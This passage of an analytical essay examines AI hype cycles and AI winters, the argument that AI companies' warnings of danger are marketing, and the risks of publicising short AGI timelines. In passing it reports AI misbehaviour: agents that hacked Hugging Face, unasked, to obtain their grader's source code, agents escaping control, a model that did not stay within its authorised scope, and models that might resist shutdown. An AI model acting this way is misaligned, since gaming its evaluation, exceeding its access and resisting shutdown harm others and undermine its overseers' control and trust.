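He also found disappointments in the areas he supported. Programs that proved mathematical theorems, for example, had run into what he called the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten options at each step, looking one step further ahead takes ten times as much work. A computer ten times as fast can therefore look only one step further in the same time, so faster hardware alone could never get these programs very far.

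Lighthill praised SHRDLU, a program that discussed and moved blocks on a simulated table, but cautioned that "One swallow does not make a summer". According to Haigh, SHRDLU's creator, Terry Winograd, later said that he had carefully scripted its famous demonstration and that the program never worked reliably, even in its tiny world.

Historians doubt that the report was as independent as it appeared. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council steered Lighthill at the start. Haigh says the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, Britain's most important centre for AI. However, Agar also shows that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he might have reached the same verdict without any steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) leaves open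 how much the steer influenced him.

The council printed replies alongside the report. The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham broadly agreed with it. Michie complained for years that Lighthill was unqualified, had worked too quickly and had consulted too few AI experts. However, the report lists about 50 people, including Minsky and John McCarthy, another founder of the field. A decade later, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Lighthill was not a neutral judge, but if he was even partly right, the cuts hit one research programme much harder than the rest of British AI.

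The US Congress barred the defence research agency ARPA from funding work without direct military relevance. Haigh dates this law to 1973 and attributes it to worries, heightened by the Vietnam War, about the military's influence over universities. Popular Science dates it to 1969. The restriction applied to all of ARPA's research, so AI laboratories would have lost some of their freedom even if they had kept every promise.

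Haigh's main evidence against a general winter is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART's membership grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, or about 23% a year, while the ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% in nine years. Google's Ngram Viewer, which counts phrases in a large collection of books, also shows "artificial intelligence" becoming more common through the 1970s. Growth in the phrase's use had stalled in the mid-1960s, supposedly a golden age for AI.

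Membership fees are weak evidence of research budgets, and Haigh accepts that the elite laboratories may have suffered. Their researchers also wrote the memoirs and gave the keynote speeches, which may be why people remember the 1970s as a winter. The decade seems to have brought tighter funding for a few prominent groups, partly for political reasons, and growing interest almost everywhere else.

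### Expert systems and the late 1980s

Haigh does accept the second winter, which he describes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. The boom before it centred on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms, suspect this infection", and corrected those that caused mistakes on test cases. Edward Feigenbaum, the approach's leading promoter, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. He also warned that Japan would overtake America in computing unless America made massive public investments, and this warning helped unlock government money.

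| Project | Promised | Achieved | Cut or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial expert systems | Software that could replace scarce, expensive specialists | XCON, which configured computer orders for the manufacturer DEC; DEC claimed that it and a related system saved over $40 million a year | Most of the expert-system industry |
| Strategic Computing, run by DARPA (ARPA's new name) | Military uses of AI, with self-driving vehicles as a test case | Good progress in speech recognition and groundwork for later self-driving research | The autonomous land vehicle, abandoned at the end of 1987 |
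| Cyc, a store of everyday knowledge | Enough common sense to learn the rest by reading | A collection that has grown to 30 million rules | Its original sponsor, which began to fall apart in 1994; a private company took over |

XCON worked, but it was expensive to maintain. It began with 480 rules, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Other companies found that software meant to replace experts required them to hire new ones, at wages the boom had driven up. Many couldn't afford to hire them, and the market shrank.

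At a conference in 1984, when AI was attracting a lot of money, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which, within five years, autonomous vehicles failed, every start-up collapsed and researchers renamed their projects to hide the connection with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". McDermott thought it unlikely, but Haigh says it arrived by the end of the decade "just as described". Haigh slightly overstates the match, since speech recognition did well and AI funding in South Korea kept rising.

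The boom and bust in expert systems fits the first three phases of Gartner's curve well. In the Ngram data, mentions of AI rose sharply in the 1980s and then fell to less than a third of their peak by 2010. But expert systems never had the recovery shown later in the curve. The field called AI revived in the 2010s through a different technology, neural networks, which a leading 1983 textbook had dismissed in two sentences.

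A boom doesn't have to end in failure. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which university researchers and start-ups were commercialising at about the same time. Databases also began with bold, disputed ideas and impressive prototypes, but companies like Oracle thrived, and their products became a standard part of business computing. Investors' excitement about both technologies was not enough to predict which would fail.

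### Historians who reject the seasons

While Haigh disputes one winter, Galanos (2023) rejects the whole idea of seasons in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on historical documents and interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain. He points out that AI is a bundle of technologies, many of which kept developing while trust and funding were low, since otherwise there would have been nothing to revive. He also objects that the word "winter" implies another one is bound to follow.

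Galanos's point about continued progress counters the claim that research stopped, but the cycle model mainly describes expectations and funding, which can fall while the technology improves. His objection to the metaphor is harder to answer, because two winters, one of them disputed, can't establish a regular cycle. Even if both happened, they had different causes and the second began over a decade after the first, so they give little basis for predicting a third.

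He suggests that hype moves from one social group to another instead of fading. For example, programmers might lose interest in an idea just as investors or politicians discover it, and a single line on a chart would hide both changes. His interviewees also described a cause of booms that doesn't depend on a timetable. Many admitted to exaggerating slightly to win funding, although they worried that hype would damage their research.

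In a later talk, *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*, Galanos (2025) argued that AI's history is inseparable from the internet's. One of his examples is ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that helped revive neural networks. It grew out of WordNet, a database of English words. A history that follows only funding for "AI" would miss much of the work that made the revival possible.

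### Following a wave with data

Researchers can track hype in several ways, and each measures something slightly different.

| Data | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of news articles | Editors' interest | Journalists may write less about a technology once it is ordinary |
| Tone of coverage | Whether writers are hopeful or afraid | Strong hope and strong fear can cancel out in an average |
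| Online searches | Curiosity | People also search for a product's name in order to use it |
| Investment | What investors will pay for | A few huge deals can hide a fall everywhere else |
| Company filings | What firms tell shareholders | A count treats AI as a risk and AI as a product alike |

*Gap Analysis between Hype Cycles and Trends in Digital Media* (2022), a typical quantitative study, compared how often digital media mentioned 17 technologies with the phases of Gartner's hype cycle. Such comparisons are useful, but if Gartner's analysts consider media coverage when they place a technology, some agreement between coverage and phase is guaranteed.

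For AI itself, Haigh's Ngram counts are the most useful because they cover several decades. Making Science Public (2025) traced particular phrases in Nexis, a database of news articles, and found that "AI bubble" took on its current meaning around 2015 and 2016. Journalists had therefore been using the phrase for six years or more when ChatGPT came out. Their warnings may still prove right, but the phrase has been a poor guide to when a crash would happen.

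Bareis studied the ChatGPT wave by reading texts rather than counting them. He used archived copies of company websites to see how firms changed their descriptions of chatbots. His searches of the New York Times returned 97 articles for "ChatGPT", 46 for "LLM" and 723 for "chatbot", and he chose 86 to analyse. Counting only articles found with "chatbot" would have made the wave look more than seven times as large as counting only those found with "ChatGPT".

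Bareis begins his account with BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, which gave wrong answers and flopped. ChatGPT, released that November, also made things up, yet it had 100 million users by February. Bareis credits its inviting design and OpenAI's success in setting the first impression. In his view, the excitement peaked with the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

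The comparison with BlenderBot suggests that presentation mattered, but it can't show how much, because ChatGPT may simply have been the better product. Bareis's method is good for explaining how the stories worked, but the timing of the peak is only an impression because he gives no monthly figures. He also concentrated on articles about ChatGPT's release and its aftermath, so his sample would include fewer later articles even if the newspaper had kept publishing at the same rate.

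### Do the years since 2022 fit?

Predictions of another winter began before ChatGPT. The German research institute HIIG suggested that AI might already be in "late summer". In *AI winter is another turn of the hype cycle*, Bennett agreed with researchers who told the BBC that the 2010s boom could be about to end. Any cooling was mild and brief, and the ChatGPT boom followed.

Gartner placed generative AI, which produces text and images, at the peak of inflated expectations in 2023 and in the trough of disillusionment in 2025. August 2025 felt like a trough to many people. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month after a long build-up, but many users were disappointed, and commentators asked whether progress was stalling. The measures described in earlier sections show what happened around that time.

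| Measure | Before GPT-5 | Late 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 50% time horizon | About an hour (early 2025) | – | At least 16 hours (spring) |
| Best FrontierMath score | – | 41% | 94% (September) |
| AI companies' combined annualised revenue | $6.4 billion (end of 2024; OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) | $30.4 billion (same three) | Over $100 billion (July; OpenAI and Anthropic only) |
| Kokotajlo's median date for AGI | 2028 (April 2025) | About 2030 | About mid-2029 (April) |

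Kokotajlo's expectations cooled during 2025, even though AI capability and revenue kept rising, and recovered in 2026. This resembles a small hype cycle, but it would be a stretch to call a shift of about two years a winter.

Anthropic's flotation more than a year later suggests that investors didn't retreat either, but one company's success can't show what happened to AI investment as a whole. One would also expect high valuations just before a crash, as in 1984, when expert-system companies were multiplying.

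Public attention is the least clear of the three. Bareis thinks the peak of the chatbot hype has probably passed, but in December 2025 Jacobin wrote that AI hype seemed only to be rising, despite doubts from well-known short sellers such as Michael Burry. Both could be right if people had grown bored with chatbots while investors became more excited about superintelligence, which would fit Galanos's idea that hype moves between groups.

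So far, these years resemble the "early usefulness" columns in the invented example more than Gartner's curve. Haigh's explanation of early AI's fragility also gives some reason to expect a different outcome. Early AI relied on a few agencies because it had little to sell, whereas today's leading companies have large and growing revenues. But a crash is still possible, since expert systems had paying customers too, and companies can go bankrupt by spending on data centres faster than sales grow, even if the technology is useful.

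### What would count against the cycle

The cycle model, as usually stated, is almost impossible to refute. Its supporters can say the trough has arrived if expectations fall, or that the peak is still to come if they keep rising. A testable version would need a measure of expectations, the size of the predicted fall and a date by which it should happen.

One possible version of the model is that yearly private investment in AI, adjusted for inflation, will fall to half its highest level by the end of 2030 because products have disappointed customers, and will then recover within ten years. These thresholds are arbitrary, but anyone with the figures could check them. If investment didn't fall that far by 2030, this version would be wrong. If it did but then stayed low, this version would be right about the winter but wrong about the recovery. A fall caused by a recession or a war over Taiwan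 wouldn't support the model, just as a law aimed at the Pentagon's influence on universities is poor evidence that AI had disappointed people in the 1970s.

Customers' behaviour would probably give earlier warning of an AI winter than headlines would. Expert systems failed commercially when companies discovered how much they cost to keep running. A similar warning today would be many businesses cancelling AI contracts because checking and correcting the output cost more than the work it saved. Disappointment with a single model, such as GPT-5, is much weaker evidence, especially if the same customers go on to buy more.

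## The argument that warnings of danger are marketing

AI companies warn that their own products could destroy jobs, escape human control or kill everyone, and many critics think these warnings help sell the products. If the critics are right, a company's prediction of when AI will cause a disaster is no more trustworthy than its prediction of when AI will cure cancer.

### What Vinsel meant by criti-hype

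Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", in a passage reproduced in Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Vinsel was complaining about critics, many of them academics, who keep a promoter's picture of extraordinary change but replace the benefits with risks. He wrote that since the 1990s university researchers had won grants to study the risks of one emerging technology after another, and had often repeated the industry's most dramatic claims.

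Suppose Meta tells advertisers that its technology is extremely good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta can control people's minds disapproves of the technology but accepts the company's claim about how well it works.

The critics Vinsel described were outsiders who had nothing to sell except their research. People who now accuse AI companies of criti-hype mean that the companies are themselves criticising the products they sell. This is a stronger charge because it usually includes a claim about motive, whereas a professor can produce criti-hype just by believing a press release.

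### The argument and who makes it

The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A warning that a product is dangerous implies that it is powerful.
2. That impression brings the company money, attention, or rules that burden its rivals.
3. Companies issue the warnings for this reason.
4. So the warnings deserve little belief.

Few critics defend the whole argument. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna focus on the link between danger and power. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender calls predictions of doom "another kind of AI hype". She says that people who expect salvation from AI and people who expect extinction agree that it is imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about the outcome. That description fits some company leaders, but not people who want governments to stop AI development, because they don't think it is inevitable.

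In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport coined the term "doom trolling" for companies' habit of publishing alarming claims about their own products. He was responding to a June 2026 report in which Anthropic discussed AI that improves itself beyond human control. He compared the report to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can't do anything about this while less cautious carmakers exist.

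Others think companies issue these warnings to get favourable laws. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Bode writes in *Selling You The End Of The World* that executives want to frighten lawmakers into passing rules the companies have written, which would excuse the companies' own abuses and make it harder for smaller or foreign rivals to compete. Jones (2026) has the same suspicion in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, but he also thinks AI could cause serious harm and worries that exaggeration will stop people from noticing it.

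The mildest versions of the argument involve no accusation of bad faith. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls warnings by Anthropic researchers criti-hype but doesn't doubt that the researchers believe them. These versions are easier to defend but give readers much less reason to reject the warnings.

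### Does danger make a product look powerful?

Serazio jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle your work emails. Some dangers do come from ability. When Anthropic warns, for example, that a model can find unknown flaws in operating systems, a customer can reasonably infer that the model is good at reading code.

Other dangers come from defects. Newport's burning trucks would frighten buyers away, not convince them that Ford made excellent engines. AI companies also warn of defects that few businesses would want in an assistant. CBS News reported that Anthropic told investors its models might resist shutdown or gain access to other people's systems without permission.

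The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) reports a debate among TechCrunch editors about whether such warnings are publicity. Kirsten Korosec suggested that stories of models breaking through restrictions might unintentionally advertise the models' abilities, since nobody would worry about losing control of a weak system. Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents didn't look like polished publicity and gave him the impression that the companies might not fully understand what their models were doing.

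Admitting that a product is risky may also help a company by making it seem more honest about the benefits. In The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the columnist Parmy Olson cites research going back to the 1940s which found that people can make an argument more persuasive by admitting its weaknesses, especially to an educated or sceptical audience. This would work even for defects, but only if the admission is fairly small, and it is hard to see "this might kill you" as a minor weakness.

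### What the warnings have brought in

Anthropic's flotation looks at first like strong evidence that warnings of danger attract investors. The risk section of its share filing ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). A month later, Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70–78 it had projected, and raised $81.3 billion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The shares closed 17% above the sale price on the first day, while American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

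But Anthropic's growth gave investors a more ordinary reason to buy. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times that of the same period a year earlier. A company growing that fast would probably have attracted investors even if it had never warned of extinction. SpaceX initially raised $75 billion in June with a filing that had 38 pages of risks, compared with 93 in Anthropic's.

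Anthropic's IPO filing is also an unlikely place for advertising, because companies have to disclose risks to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote little there about risks to everyone else. Anthropic treats danger in the filing as a threat to its income. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's statement that a serious incident at any leading AI company could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business".

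Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, researchers can study the effect more directly by comparing the share price with the rest of the market on days when the company publishes a warning and nothing else. If the warnings reliably raised the price, that would be much better evidence than one successful flotation.

AI companies don't seem to rely on fear in their advertisements to customers. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In the examples he describes, AI organises a book club or helps write a child's fan letter. If warnings of danger work as marketing, they probably work on investors, recruits and governments.

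The attention that warnings attract isn't always welcome. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers for allegedly building models that they knew could cause catastrophic harm. Public warnings may help the plaintiffs by showing that the companies had thought about such harm.

The evidence for regulatory capture is mixed. Compliance costs can favour large companies. If a rule cost every developer $20 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue, but a start-up earning $100 million would pay 20%. To show capture, however, critics need to show that the company promoted a rule that burdens its rivals more.

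Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* describes a bill, drafted by Anthropic, under which regulators would block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Zeteo objects that these thresholds are far too high. If they are, Anthropic may be trying to limit its own obligations, which supports Bode's claim that companies want rules that excuse them. But high thresholds don't support the claim that companies want rules to crush start-ups, because they would probably apply first to the most capable models, including Anthropic's own.

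### Why companies issue them

Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, gives the best-known reply to this charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He points out that many people with no AI company to promote give the same warnings. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, over half of the researchers put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more, and most of them were academics. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

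This shows that concern is common outside the companies, but Alexander gives no matching figure for company staff, so it doesn't show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, as he claims. Outsiders can also have something to gain, since academics want grants, as Vinsel noted, and safety organisations want donations.

Alexander's second argument is that the leaders of AI companies were worried about the technology before they started them. Dario Amodei took part in a long written debate about the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

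These dates are good evidence that the leaders didn't invent the fear to sell a product. But someone can hold a sincere belief for ten years and still choose when to publicise it for commercial reasons. Cynics can also point to Altman's early statement that he wanted regulation that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", since he soon founded a company that he presumably counted among the good guys.

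Newport argues that if the leaders of AI companies think their products might destroy humanity, the only moral response is to stop building them and try to stop everyone else. If they don't think so, he says, they are frightening millions of people for profit. He leaves out a third possibility, that a company sincerely considers its product terribly dangerous but keeps building it because it thinks quitting would be more dangerous. It might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it quits and its less careful rivals carry on, but 15% if it stays in the race. That estimate may be wrong, and it is very convenient for people who will become rich by acting on it. Newport could still condemn the company for gambling with other people's lives, but he can't infer that it is lying about the danger just because it keeps building.

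Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of its motives than its words are. In September 2026, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would delay its share offering until 2027 because of safety concerns, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

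Bode dismissed Anthropic's June remarks about slowing down as "free marketing" because the company committed itself to nothing. That criticism is weaker against a company that gives up a product launch or a large sum of money, as OpenAI did. But OpenAI may have had less flattering reasons for both decisions. Olson had written in April that it had management problems and was burning cash, so it might have wanted more time before showing investors its accounts. And any company might hold back a product that doesn't follow instructions. The decisions are therefore moderate evidence that OpenAI's leaders take the danger seriously. They would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had been ready to list and customers had wanted the model as it was.

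### Motive and truth

A warning can be true even if the motive for it is purely commercial. A company that sells smoke alarms profits when people fear fires, but fires are still a real danger. Motive matters because it affects how likely a company would be to issue the same warning if there were no danger.

The table starts with a reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. The other numbers are invented too.

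| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that would warn either way | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| A company that gains from warning but prefers to be accurate | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Someone who loses a lot by warning | 40% | 4% | 53% |

In the top row, the warning provides no evidence, so the reader should still think the chance is 10%. Dropping to 1% because the company is untrustworthy would be a mistake, since the marketing argument can at most cancel the evidence a warning provides. People who conclude that AI is safe because its makers want to sell it are making a different claim, which needs its own evidence.

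Some critics provide evidence against the warnings. Olson notes that national statistics show no obvious loss of jobs to AI, and that in a survey of 6,000 executives, 90% of businesses reported no effect on employment over three years. This is a good reason to doubt that mass unemployment has begun. It is a weaker objection to Amodei's January 2026 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

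Seymour also disputes the substance of the warnings. He thinks a language model has no goals of its own, any more than a thermostat does. He argues that researchers describe a model as having goals because this helps them predict what it will do, but then treat those goals as real causes that could produce new goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

Seymour is right that a pattern in a machine's behaviour doesn't prove that it has an inner life, but the danger depends mostly on the behaviour. WYSO reports that most of the OpenAI agents that hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to get the source code of the program that would grade them. Nobody had asked them to. Whether or not the agents "really" wanted the code, they took harmful steps to get it. This is a long way from extinction, but his argument doesn't rule out further steps of the same kind.

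### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and published only a small version of it. The company said it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Olson treats this as an early example of fear as marketing. She writes that when OpenAI finally released the model, the only result was that people became more curious about the company's work. That curiosity supports the premise that warnings attract attention. OpenAI had no product to sell in February, but attention was valuable to it because it set up a for-profit arm in March and received $1 billion from Microsoft in July.

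The absence of disaster after GPT-2's release is weak evidence about OpenAI's motive, because an unlikely harm can still be worth warning about. The company described the staged release as an experiment in how to publish such models. That makes sense if OpenAI didn't know how bad the misuse would be, but it would also have been an easy way to get publicity. GPT-2 wrote passable paragraphs, but its text became incoherent within a page or so. OpenAI was probably too worried, and the press made the warning sound more dramatic by reporting that the model was too dangerous to release, but neither point shows that the company was pretending.

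### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a similar announcement in April 2026 about a far more capable model. It said that Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, and that only selected companies, including Apple and Amazon, would get access. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, these companies would look for weaknesses and fix them before others could use such a model to exploit them.

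Olson saw "the strong whiff of a marketing strategy" in AI companies' warnings and mentioned that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. She also found the company's evidence "unsettling" and conceded that outsiders couldn't judge the warning without access to the model.

Some outsiders did get access to the model, including METR. On METR's time-horizon tests, which include cybersecurity tasks, it did far better than models from early 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that runs its own tests, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that AI's cyber abilities were improving quickly. These findings make it very unlikely that Anthropic was passing off a weak model as a strong one, which would be a buyer's main concern.

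To judge whether Anthropic had to withhold Mythos, an evaluator would have to estimate how much harm attackers could do with the model that they couldn't do with existing tools, and how quickly defenders could repair the flaws it found. A restricted release can also serve a commercial purpose by introducing a product to some of the world's largest companies. But Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else while the restriction lasted, and its partners were well placed to notice if the flaws weren't real. A company that only wanted attention could have made a vaguer claim at less risk. The Mythos warning was probably both effective promotion and largely accurate about what the model could do.

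### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI, his former employer, were "gambling with our lives". The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the posts had 169 million views within days and quotes Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for solving the problem. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at over 10%.

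Coxon anticipated the charge that warnings are marketing and denied it. *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, reports his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press, and admit their fears in private. If warnings were mainly advertising, one would expect executives to sound more frightened in public than among colleagues. But this is one former employee's account, and outsiders can't check it without seeing private messages.

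Alexander thinks Coxon probably also gave up millions of dollars in shares by resigning, though the exact sum is uncertain. Anthony Ha, another TechCrunch editor, distinguished Coxon from executives for this reason.

Critics on the right suspected Coxon of a different motive. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) pointed out that he had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation whose backer funds campaigns for AI regulation, and that prominent safety advocates had shared his posts within minutes. It also reported claims that he had spent less than two months at Anthropic. When a television interviewer asked whether he had worked with any third parties, Coxon said, "Not at all." Anthropic would be unlikely to choose an activist for strict regulation to promote it, so these critics and those who saw a sales pitch can't both be right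 about his main purpose. Both groups inferred his motive from who might benefit, but almost any statement about AI benefits someone.

A better reason for caution about a single resignation is that a large company may well have one employee who leaves with a public warning even if the danger is small. If each of 1,000 employees has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The public will hear from that person but not from the employees who stayed quiet. A resignation is therefore weaker evidence of danger than the bottom row of the table suggests, however sincere the person is. Hubinger's agreement adds to the evidence because he has a senior post and directly relevant expertise.

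Several critics thought journalists had been credulous. Prospect magazine describes an episode of the BBC's Newsnight in which Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" and the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." It also quotes Bender, who lamented that the media treat industry insiders as the experts and put everyone else in a "sceptics box". Jones complained that reporters repeated round numbers without asking for evidence.

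The complaint about numbers is fair. Ha described "over 10%" as a subjective probability with no calculation that anyone could check. An interviewer could have asked what would have to happen for AI to kill everyone, which steps Hubinger thought most doubtful, and what would change his mind. But Jones goes too far when he says Coxon had no evidence. Agents had escaped OpenAI's control several times that year, and Coxon mentioned the Hugging Face attack himself. Reporters could have told their audience that the incidents were real and that inferring a risk of extinction from them was a matter of judgement.

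### The objection that deflating hype misses the harm

Prospect also repeats the common complaint that stories of extinction distract people from present harms such as lost privacy and stolen work. Researchers have tested this claim in experiments. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer make a similar complaint about critics who call AI hype. They define hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something it can't, so calling AI hype is a technical claim about what works. They argue that many harms don't depend on whether the tools work well.

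One of their examples is the American government's use of AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners for their political speech. The system will flag the wrong people, but if officials want to frighten people into silence, these mistakes may help, because nobody can be sure of being safe. Blix and Glimmer similarly point out that AI can produce political propaganda in bulk without being accurate.

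Claims that AI will soon replace workers are advertising, according to Bender and Hanna. Blix and Glimmer reply, in their third example, that the advertising is aimed at investors and employers, and that workers hear a threat. Employers can use that threat to hold down pay even if AI does the job worse. Cheap furniture drove out better furniture without matching its quality, and Blix and Glimmer expect something similar to happen to tutoring and programming.

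This is a good reason for critics to do more than call a forecast "hype". Even if Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs is exaggerated, those workers could still face pay cuts. But Blix and Glimmer underrate what accurate criticism can do. A threat to replace workers is much less effective if they know the employer can't carry it out, so a union would gain from good evidence about what AI can and can't do. Blix and Glimmer accept that correcting false claims is important, and their disagreement with other critics is about how much else remains to be done.

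### How to tell a promotional warning from a sincere one

The best evidence that a speaker believes a warning is an action they would be unlikely to take otherwise. Examples include making a large financial sacrifice that has no better commercial explanation and supporting a rule that would hit the speaker's own company hardest. Publishing a report, or calling for a slowdown that will happen only if every rival agrees, is weaker evidence because it requires little sacrifice.

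Another way to test a company's warnings is to compare what it tells different audiences. A company that tells legislators AI might kill everyone and tells investors the risk is negligible is misleading at least one of them. Anthropic passes a basic version of this test because it mentioned existential risk in its share filing. Internal messages would be a stricter test. Messages that showed executives laughing at the danger they described in public would give the marketing argument the evidence of motive it now lacks, but if Coxon is right, the messages would show executives taking the danger seriously in private.

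A sincere speaker also has reason to make a warning specific and to let others check it. Outside testers can confirm or refute a claim like "Our model can find serious flaws in widely used software", but they can't do that with "AI could be catastrophic", so a company that only wants publicity loses nothing by saying it.

These tests can be applied to a promise Amodei made on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that the company will pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. Anthropic will decide what is necessary, so it could claim to have kept the promise without slowing down. It would be hard to call the company's warning of danger a sales pitch if it held back a finished model for several months, while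 customers were waiting and a rival was about to release something similar, and let outside evaluators examine the reason.

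## Whether publishing short timelines backfires

People who expect AGI soon have to decide whether to say so in public. Some critics think that if a publicised date passes without AGI, people will ignore later warnings. Others think that talk of imminent AGI attracts money, talent and governments, and so brings AGI closer.

### The crying-wolf argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

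1. People remember the date in a warning and forget the probability.
2. The date will probably pass without the event.
3. When it does, people respond less to later warnings, including those from other forecasters.
4. This loss outweighs whatever good the early warning did.
5. So people who expect AGI soon should not publicise early dates.

The first premise has good support. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened. Journalists sometimes start earlier, as they did with the January 2026 headlines about Kokotajlo's "delay".

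Even people close to the forecasters can misjudge their timelines. In mid-2025 Valentine, a blogger who joined the community around the forum LessWrong in 2011, proposed in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that the community reconsider its focus on doom if life in 2028 still felt basically the same. He compared its warnings to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to keep rising. Oliver Habryka replied that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032–2037 the most likely period, so 2028 was the wrong time for a review according to roughly 80% of registered predictions. Valentine said he hadn't known that, because almost everyone he heard from was worried about the next few years.

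In the same discussion, Kokotajlo said he had sincerely believed the early date in AI 2027. A forecaster who hides such a belief to protect his reputation also misleads people.

The second premise follows from many forecasters' own numbers. In Kokotajlo's AGI forecast from early 2026, which Ord reproduces, the most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that AGI would exist by then. So by his own estimate, a warning that named 2028 would probably end up looking wrong.

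### How much a missed date should matter

As with Anthropic's date, how much a miss should count against a forecaster depends on the probability he gave. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be well informed or an alarmist. AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if the forecaster is well informed, and a 2% chance if he is an alarmist. When 2028 ends without AGI, the listener's confidence that the forecaster is well informed should fall only from 50% to about 42%. If the listener had heard "30%" as "90%", it would fall to about 9%.

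Even an unlikely danger can justify a warning, but the chance has to be high enough to outweigh the cost of a false alarm. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* recommends combining the probability of a hazard with the losses that would follow from each decision. In a simple version, let p be the chance that the danger comes early, B the harm that a warning would then prevent, and D the harm that a false alarm does by weakening later warnings. Warning is worthwhile if

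p × B > (1 − p) × D,

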